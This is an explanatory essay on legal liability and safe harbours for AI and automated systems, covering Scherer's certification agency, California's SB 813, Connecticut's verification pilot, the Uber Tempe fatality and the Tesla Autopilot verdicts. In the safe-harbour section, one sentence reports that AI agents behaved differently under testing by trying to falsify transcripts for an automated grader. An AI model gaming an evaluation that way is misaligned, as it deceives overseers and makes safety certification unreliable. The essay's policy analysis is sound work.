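A regulator that cannot block a model can still influence its developer by changing what the developer owes after an accident. If a system passes a safety test, the law can give the developer a safe harbour that makes it harder for injured people to sue. California considered a very strong safe harbour for AI but dropped it, and Connecticut adopted a weak one in 2026. American makers of high-risk medical devices already have protection that is close to immunity.

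### Scherer's agency

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. If a certified system injured someone, the victim would have to prove that a company had been negligent. The companies behind an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect full damages from any of them.

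A developer applying for a certificate would disclose the system's source code, the environments in which it had tested the system, and the results. The agency's staff would then run their own tests. They could limit a certificate to particular settings and would use a faster procedure for new versions.

Scherer would have an agency judge safety because a judge and jury see only one accident. The parties choose the evidence and hire the experts, and the people who benefited from the system are usually absent. If a financial AI makes one terrible investment but still leaves its client richer overall, the client has no reason to sue. Lawyers also pick cases that are likely to pay well, which may not involve the most dangerous systems. An agency can compare many products, investigate on its own initiative and act before anyone is hurt.

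Courts are better than regulators at establishing what happened in a particular accident. They can make a company hand over its design documents and have long experience dividing responsibility among several companies. Scherer therefore leaves decisions about negligence and compensation to them. A judge would also decide before trial whether the system was still the certified version when it caused the harm. If a company had modified it, that company and those after it in the supply chain would be strictly liable, while the earlier ones would keep their protection.

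Scherer suggested that limits on dismissal could shield such an agency from politicians. After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer count on them.

### One injury under both rules

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, causing $1 million in losses. One company developed its software, another built the robot, and a delivery firm operated it.

| What went wrong | If the agency had certified the robot | If the robot was uncertified |
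|---|---|---|
| The software made a rare error that careful testing would not have found | The pedestrian gets nothing | Any of the three companies owes her $1 million |
| The delivery firm ignored a broken sensor | The delivery firm pays if she proves its negligence | Any of the three companies owes her $1 million |
| The delivery firm altered the software, and the change caused the accident | The delivery firm is strictly liable; the other two pay only if they were negligent | Any of the three companies owes her $1 million |

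For an uncertified robot, a company that pays the full sum can sue the other two for their shares.

Scherer also proposes a public fund for people who are harmed by certified systems and win in court but cannot collect. As he describes it, the fund pays only if every private company involved in the system's development or operation is insolvent. If the careless delivery firm were bankrupt but the blameless developer were solvent, the pedestrian would apparently receive nothing. The fund would be fairer if it covered any judgment that a victim cannot collect.

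Developers would also be exempt from strict liability while testing uncertified systems under the agency's rules, which might include a ban on testing on networked computers. The Hugging Face attack, which came from a supposedly isolated test, shows the risk of this exemption. A developer can follow reasonable rules and still harm outsiders, so the exemption should not cover harm outside the test.

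### California's abandoned shield

California's SB 813 originally went much further than Scherer's proposal. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate would have been a complete defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except where the defendant's misconduct was intentional. It would have protected operators and users as well as developers.

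The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The shield would also have given operators a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might help a victim prove intent.

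A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill with the usual argument that private verifiers can keep up with AI. That is not a reason for a certificate to defeat a victim's claim. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to become certifiers. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but it would still have gained influence from the bill.

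The committee replaced the shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A victim could rebut this presumption with evidence. By July 2026 the presumption had also been removed, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no protection from liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 without the liability shield, although AI Frontiers had reported that the whole bill failed. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028 but lets developers decide whether to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that someone audited the system under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This applies whether or not the system did well, so a developer might try to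 take credit for an audit that criticised its system. The victim's lawyers would then want the jury to see the criticism.

### Connecticut's evidence rule

Connecticut's legislature passed its pilot twice in 2026, first in *Public Act No. 26-15* and then, with different dates, in *Public Act No. 26-100*, which replaced the first version. The pilot now takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and developers can choose whether to seek verification.

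If someone sues over an injury or property damage, the developer can tell the court that an IVO verified its model. The act does not specify how much weight this evidence should carry. The verification must cover the kind of harm in the lawsuit, so a developer could not use a data privacy certificate to defend against an injury claim. A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It also cannot use the certificate to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency.

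This help in court is probably a small incentive for developers to volunteer, although Fathom calls it meaningful. In the debate over SB 813, the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that companies can already argue in court that they followed a good safety standard. The Connecticut rule may even leave a verified developer with one fewer argument when the state sues. If the help is this limited, it also takes little away from victims.

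The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, according to the legislature's analysis (Connecticut General Assembly (2026)). Few injury lawsuits will have reached a verdict by then, only 15 months after the pilot starts, so the evaluators will be able to count the developers that volunteered but will learn little about what happened to victims.

### Federal approval of medical devices

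The United States has had a much stronger form of protection for makers of medical devices since the Supreme Court decided *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The doctor inflated the balloon beyond the pressure limit on the label, which also warned against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, arguing that it had designed and labelled the catheter badly.

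The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. A 1976 law bars states from setting safety requirements for a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. Eight of the nine justices held that a jury verdict against Medtronic would amount to such a requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned, much as Scherer later did, that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to sue.

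Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules. They can also sue over most devices that reached the market by a quicker route, which relies on similarity to an existing product. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by that route and gave premarket approval to only 32. Manufacturers therefore get the strongest protection for devices that went through the most thorough review. California's original shield did not link protection to thorough review, because certifiers would have written their own plans and the attorney general could not have modified them.

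Even a thorough system can miss a fault when a product changes. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, as a modification of an earlier product. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because some wires had fractured inside patients. A federal judge dismissed the patients' claims in 2009, relying on *Riegel*. The next year Medtronic agreed to a $268 million settlement, which patients had to negotiate after losing in court.

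### Does the argument for a safe harbour work?

The argument for a safe harbour has three premises:

1. Systems that pass the test are safer than systems that do not.
2. The promise of protection leads developers to do safety work they would otherwise skip.
3. People injured by certified systems still receive compensation.

How well tests predict safety depends on the kind of harm. An agency can repeat a braking test on a delivery robot hundreds of times and later compare the results with accident records. It is much harder to test a general-purpose model for everything its users might ask it to do. The model may also behave differently when tested, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to falsify their transcripts for an automated grader. Scherer concedes that experts on today's AI may struggle to assess the next generation of systems.

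The 737 MAX and the Sprint Fidelis, a defibrillator lead, both passed federal review and later failed. Reviewers may have stopped many worse products, so two failures cannot show that certification is useless. But both were modified versions of older designs, so a certificate should cover a particular version, use and type of harm. Connecticut comes close to this, because its independent verification organizations (IVOs) must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change.

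Developers would probably respond to a large enough reward, but the reward can be much larger than the gain in safety. Suppose an uncertified system would cause $10 million of harm a year, and the changes needed for a certificate would reduce this to $8 million. Suppose also that victims of the certified system recover only a quarter of their losses, because negligence is hard to prove. Under Scherer's rules, the developer would pay:

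without a certificate: $10 million

with a certificate: $8 million × ¼ = $2 million

The certificate saves the developer $8 million a year but prevents only $2 million of harm. The victims pay the other $6 million instead of the developer. If strict liability applied to every system, the developer would still have a reason to spend up to $2 million a year on the same changes.

Strict liability for everyone might lead companies to withdraw useful products that they could not make perfectly safe, which Scherer wants to avoid. His scheme would also protect certified developers less than California's original shield, because they would still have to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that the shield would give developers little economic reason to do more than the certifier required.

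Neither scheme works well for catastrophes. If a developer could not pay all the damages from a $100 billion disaster, it gains little from protection against the part it could not pay. Scherer accepts that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, the law may need to require approval before sale, as it does for drugs.

Compensation is the weakest part of the argument. Connecticut's rule lets victims keep their claims, but under Scherer's they receive nothing when a certified system causes harm without negligence, and California's shield would have defeated most claims even when a company was careless. This is especially unfair to bystanders. A patient accepts some risk from a medical device in the hope of getting better, while a pedestrian gains nothing from someone else's delivery robot. The EU's new directive is better for victims because passing a test gives the developer no general protection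 from liability.

A law can protect companies from lawsuits and still compensate injured people. In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits against the makers of childhood vaccines and created a fund for people the vaccines injured. A tax on each dose finances the fund, and claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A similar fund for certified AI systems could charge developers according to how widely their systems were used. It would suit physical injuries from robots or diagnostic software better than cyberattacks, where a single event could empty the fund and it might be unclear which model was involved.

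### When the certifier is wrong

A certifier that approves a dangerous system contributes to any accident the system causes, because it saw the test results and could have refused approval. A private certifier also earned a fee. The certifier's responsibility is usually smaller than the developer's, because it did not design the system and relies on the developer for much of its information. It should pay a share of the damages when its carelessness contributed to the harm, for example if it skipped a test or ignored a bad result.

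The US government has broad but not complete immunity for mistakes in approving products. In 1973, a lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people. American regulators had certified the plane after spot-checking Boeing's work. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government was immune because deciding how much of a manufacturer's work to check was a policy judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court let a family sue after their baby caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required.

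This distinction is sensible. Officials with limited staff have to choose what to check, and courts would be poor at second-guessing every choice, but nobody has discretion to skip a compulsory test. If Congress listed the tests that an AI regulator must complete before approving a system, victims could more easily hold the government responsible.

Private certifiers can face larger claims. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP went out of business in 2010, leaving the certifier as an obvious target for compensation claims. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

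Certifiers have a good case for some immunity. Victims of a wrong approval can sue, while people who would have benefited from a wrongly rejected system may never know it, so a certifier that worried only about the victims would reject too much. But if the law protects both the developer and the certifier, the victim bears the loss from their mistakes. California's original bill came close to this, since it protected the developer and provided no penalty for a bad certifier except losing its designation. The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifier but leave the developer open to lawsuits, which is fairer to victims but may be unfair to a developer that has to pay damages for the verifier's carelessness as well as its own. Capping the verifier's liability and requiring it to carry insurance would at least let victims recover something from it.

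Scherer also wants the public to learn from mistaken approvals. Whenever a victim won a negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the agency he proposes would have to publish a report like those the NTSB writes after plane crashes. But most lawsuits settle before a verdict, so the agency would write few reports. Each would also be about a system the agency had approved. A separate accident investigator could start work without waiting for a verdict.

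## The Uber test-car death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. The NTSB found failures by the car's safety driver, Uber, Herzberg and the state. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

### How the NTSB investigates

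Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. According to the NTSB, it adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new recommendations in 2025. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

The NTSB gets much of its evidence through the party system, in which it invites companies and agencies involved in an accident to lend it technical staff. They help collect the facts under an NTSB investigator. Parties may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. They can propose their own conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on it. A federal judge has held that the president may dismiss the members.

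The board's statement of probable cause usually comes with a list of contributing factors. A statute bars people suing for damages from using any part of the board's accident report. This gives a company's engineers less reason to hide a mistake, because no jury in a damages suit will read the board's conclusions about it. Litigants can still use the investigators' separate factual reports, and the statute does not apply to criminal trials.

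### What the software detected

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

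| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
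| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned to that type of object. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of following the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

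The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber had not programmed it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian. Uber's safety drivers regularly encountered jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking.

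By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. For such emergencies, Uber had programmed a one-second pause called "action suppression". During the pause, the software checked whether the danger was real. The safety driver could take over in that time, but no alarm told her to. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

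The pause probably mattered less than the late recognition. Uber also limited how quickly the software could build up its braking, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. If braking had begun immediately under that limit, the car would have lost roughly:

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph

The car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The software had already failed for more than four seconds to recognise that she was walking into the car's path.

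### The backups Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to prioritize between competing commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its factory system, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly. By December 2018 Uber had solved the technical problem of running both systems together by changing its radar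 frequency and working with Volvo.

Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one watched the road and the other recorded unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. GM's affiliate Cruise was using two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Vasquez was therefore alone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

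The NTSB attributed this distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Better software can make the problem worse, because the person supervising it has less to do. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that Uber's managers had been complacent too, because they dropped the second employee while everything was going well.

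A camera in each car faced the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and fired the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

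### Probable cause

The NTSB adopted its findings in November 2019. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- Uber did not supervise its safety drivers effectively.
- Uber had no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency.
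- Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The first three, in the NTSB's view, all resulted from Uber's inadequate safety culture.

The statement does not list the software's errors. The NTSB reasoned that software under development is bound to make mistakes, so the safety of a road test depends on the backups. This reasoning is useful for prevention, because Uber could have kept a second person in the car even though it could not have promised faultless test software.

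Putting Vasquez's distraction in a separate category is harder to justify. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but the tests suggest the factory brakes might have done the same. "Probable cause" therefore shouldn't be read as the largest share of responsibility, although a newspaper reader could easily take it that way.

Arizona contributed mostly through inaction. Companies could test with someone in the car without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan. To test without anyone inside, they had to send the state a written statement, but the state had no process for checking it. California required a permit in both cases and could ask for more information before granting one.

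### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB asked Arizona to require safety plans and have experts review them before allowing tests. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to evaluate developers' safety assessments and make submitting them mandatory. Submission was voluntary at the time. Only 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while California alone had approved 62 for testing.

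Neither Arizona nor the federal government had to accept the NTSB's recommendations. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB finished its report 20 months later, any other developer could still test there as Uber had. In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March.

Recommendations can take effect quickly when someone with the power to carry them out accepts them. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately.

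Uber changed a great deal before the NTSB made any formal recommendations. It restored the second employee, removed the one-second pause, installed cameras that alert an inattentive driver and a supervisor, and set up a separate safety department. NTSB investigators had discussed safety problems with the company during the investigation, but that was only one of several reasons for Uber to improve. It had also commissioned its own outside review, lost its permission to test in Arizona and, as Fortune (2019) reported, settled with Herzberg's family.

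### The prosecutions

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had previously partnered with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a potential conflict of interest, according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. Polk's office returned the case to Maricopa County to decide whether to charge the driver, according to KNAU's *Arizona Prosecutor Says Uber Not Criminally Liable in Crash* (2019).

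Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023) describes the hearing. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was inevitable.

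The lawyers also disagreed about what Vasquez had been looking at. Prosecutors said she was watching the television show. The defence said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. That would have made Uber's part in the distraction more important. She had earlier told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat and she was using the tablet. The tablet's data contradicted the last claim. The camera facing her did not show the phone, so the NTSB inferred what she was watching from her gaze and the streaming records. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the prosecution's and defence's accounts.

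### Do the outcomes conflict?

The NTSB was looking for causes, while the prosecutors had to prove a crime. A company can have a poor safety culture without breaking a criminal law, and the 737 MAX cases had the same difficulty with failures spread across a company. Polk could therefore have accepted everything the NTSB later found about Uber and still declined to charge it.

It is impossible to tell whether she would have. She cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's supervision of drivers, and she did not give her reasons. She might have thought the evidence was weak, which calls for a better investigation, or that the law did not cover this kind of corporate failure, which only a legislature can fix. A prosecutor who clears a company after a death should explain whether the obstacle was the evidence or the law, especially when another office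 has already withdrawn over its ties to that company.

Each decision may have been defensible, but the combined result was lopsided. Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime, although other people's decisions also contributed to Herzberg's death. The NTSB had no power to correct this imbalance, and if Vasquez had committed a crime, prosecutors could not have corrected it by letting her off.

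### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it can end up taking the blame. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it, much as the front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But no instrument directly showed the operators the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they relied on a misleading reading from another tank. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

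Elish expects blame to settle on the nearest human when an accident is immediately big news, but she does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians largely escaped blame, partly because investigators had spent months studying the cause before the public heard about the overdoses.

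Tempe fits that description. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the driver. The NTSB did not publish its preliminary account of the software failures until two months later. Vasquez's job also had the features that worry Elish. Uber relied on Vasquez to step in at the last moment after long stretches with nothing to do, which people are bad at.

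But Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a clear view of the road, could override the software by touching the brake or the wheel, and did not have to interpret confusing instruments. She also knew that Uber prohibited phone use. The defence's version might reduce her fault somewhat, but it would not explain why she looked down for 26.5 seconds on a public road, and it was fair to hold her responsible for that.

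Elish's idea works better as a criticism of how much blame Vasquez received compared with everyone else. Uber designed a job that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and had already caught 18 drivers using their phones. Any competent manager could have foreseen that another driver would do the same. The NTSB said most of this, so its report does not protect the technology at her expense, even though its statement of probable cause begins with her. The criminal process comes closer to a moral crumple zone, because it punished the last failure and none of the earlier ones.

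The same situation can arise wherever a company asks someone to supervise an AI system. A hospital might require a doctor to approve hundreds of software diagnoses a day, nearly all of them correct, and then blame the doctor for missing one that was wrong. An investigator should ask how often people in that job catch errors under normal conditions. If most of them would have missed the error, the main fault lies in the design of the job.

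### How people blame drivers and machines

Experiments suggest that the public would not make this correction unprompted. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019) asked people to divide the blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary and a secondary driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine.

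When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said the public and perhaps the courts would tend to excuse the technology, and therefore carmakers. He suggested that regulation might be needed to make up for this, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. If juries also excuse the technology, a manufacturer whose car shares control with a human would have less to fear from lawsuits and less reason to fix its share of the problem.

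Jurors, however, hear far more than participants in an experiment do, including evidence about managers and engineers who do not appear in a short story about two drivers. The results also can't show how blame should have been divided. But they do give a safety regulator a good reason to investigate the machine's errors just as thoroughly when a human has also made a mistake.

### Do the companies have too much influence?

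The obvious criticism of the party system is that it lets companies help investigate themselves. Their engineers know which records exist and can suggest innocent explanations early. They also learn what investigators are finding, which could help a company facing lawsuits.

The parties to the Tempe inquiry were two Volvo companies, Uber's self-driving unit and the Arizona Department of Transportation. All of them stood to gain if the inquiry concentrated on the driver, Vasquez. Neither she nor Herzberg's family was a party. Vasquez gave an interview, but no technical expert took part in the fact-finding on her behalf. Herzberg, who was killed, could not explain why she crossed where she did. The median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, though signs told people to use the crosswalk. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash. The NTSB described the path but did not list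 it as a contributing factor.

The NTSB also needed the companies' help to understand the evidence. Uber supplied the data and a playback showing how its software had classified Herzberg. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but those did not record the software's classifications. Uber reported, based on its own simulation, that its updated software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

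The NTSB's final report criticizes both Uber and Arizona, even though both took part in the investigation. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an NTSB investigator chaired the group that examined the automation. The board wrote the conclusions and didn't need Uber's approval. The NTSB can also remove a party that breaks its rules, as it did with Tesla in another 2018 investigation. OpenAI had much more control over METR's inquiry than Uber had over the NTSB's. Without Uber's engineers, the NTSB might have misread the data or taken much longer to understand it.

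An AI accident investigator should therefore let the developer's engineers help, but also give the user and the victims a technical representative, paid from public funds if necessary. The investigator should also be able to run the system or have an independent laboratory do so. Independent testing is worth the expense. Volvo's claim about its brakes became much more believable after Thatcham, an outside tester, tested the car on a track with a dummy in front of it.

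## The Tesla Autopilot cases and how responsibility is divided

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Since 2016, the NTSB, the road-safety regulator NHTSA and a federal jury in Miami have all judged this technology. Each addressed a different question, and only the jury had to assign percentages of responsibility.

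| Body | Its question | Its conclusion | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Why did particular crashes happen? | Drivers relied on Autopilot too much, and its design let them | Recommend changes |
| NHTSA | Do the cars have a safety defect? | Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive | Seek or order a recall |
| Jury, 2025 | Who must compensate two victims of one crash? | The driver was 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent | Award damages |

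### What the NTSB found

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to give way and that Brown had not been paying attention because he relied too much on the automation. The NTSB also criticised Autopilot's design, which let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

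The NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. Tesla judged attention by detecting hands on the steering wheel, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. The NTSB sent the recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

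In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation, but it published data that investigators had not yet verified, suggesting that Huang had ignored warnings. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party that April, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. Removal was a mild punishment for a company that preferred to argue its case in public, but the NTSB could still demand Tesla's data.

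In 2020, the NTSB criticised both Tesla and Huang. Autopilot had steered towards the barrier because of its limitations. Huang had not reacted, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. The board listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor.

### NHTSA's investigations and the recall

NHTSA had also examined the Williston crash, and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect, eight months before the NTSB criticised the design. Autopilot had worked much as Tesla intended, so a search for malfunctions would find little. The NTSB focused more on whether the design suited the people using it.

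NHTSA later investigated many more crashes and reached a view close to the NTSB's. It found that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use", even though the system was easy to switch on and inspired confidence. It also considered the name misleading, since other carmakers used more cautious words such as "assist". In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, which gave them the least reason to watch the road.

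In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. A software update added warnings and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly misused it, but did not restrict the system to suitable roads. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the update. The crash count alone does not show that the update failed, because nobody knows how many crashes would have happened without the update.

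More than six years passed between the NTSB's recommendations and the recall. Tesla says NHTSA had rejected those recommendations in the meantime.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car's speed to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

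McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, that gave him about 11 seconds to see it. The car's cameras detected the Tahoe from about 170 feet, less than two seconds before impact. The car did not brake or sound an alarm for the obstacles. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert, which was of little use to McGee because he was reaching for the floor.

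McGee was therefore in a better position than Tesla to prevent the crash in the final seconds, but Tesla had opportunities to prevent it earlier. Its manual said that Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on anywhere along this two-lane county road. McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict him.

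McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at a stop sign was his job, but he said he expected it to stop for a parked car.

### How the jury divided responsibility

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee and continued their case against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of their claims but sent those about defective design and inadequate warnings to trial. She held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025). According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first case with a third-party victim, as earlier ones had involved injured Tesla drivers.

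The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safeguards:

- a location limit that prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all these features or could have prevented this crash. It also argued that a car should not stop when its driver is telling it to go.

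Tesla's reply is strongest on braking and weaker on the location limit, because Tesla had written that restriction into its own manual. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' case depended on the claim that Autopilot had made him more willing to look away. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, thought the later recall's remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash by suspending McGee from using Autopilot that day.

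In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of this compensation was:

33% × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

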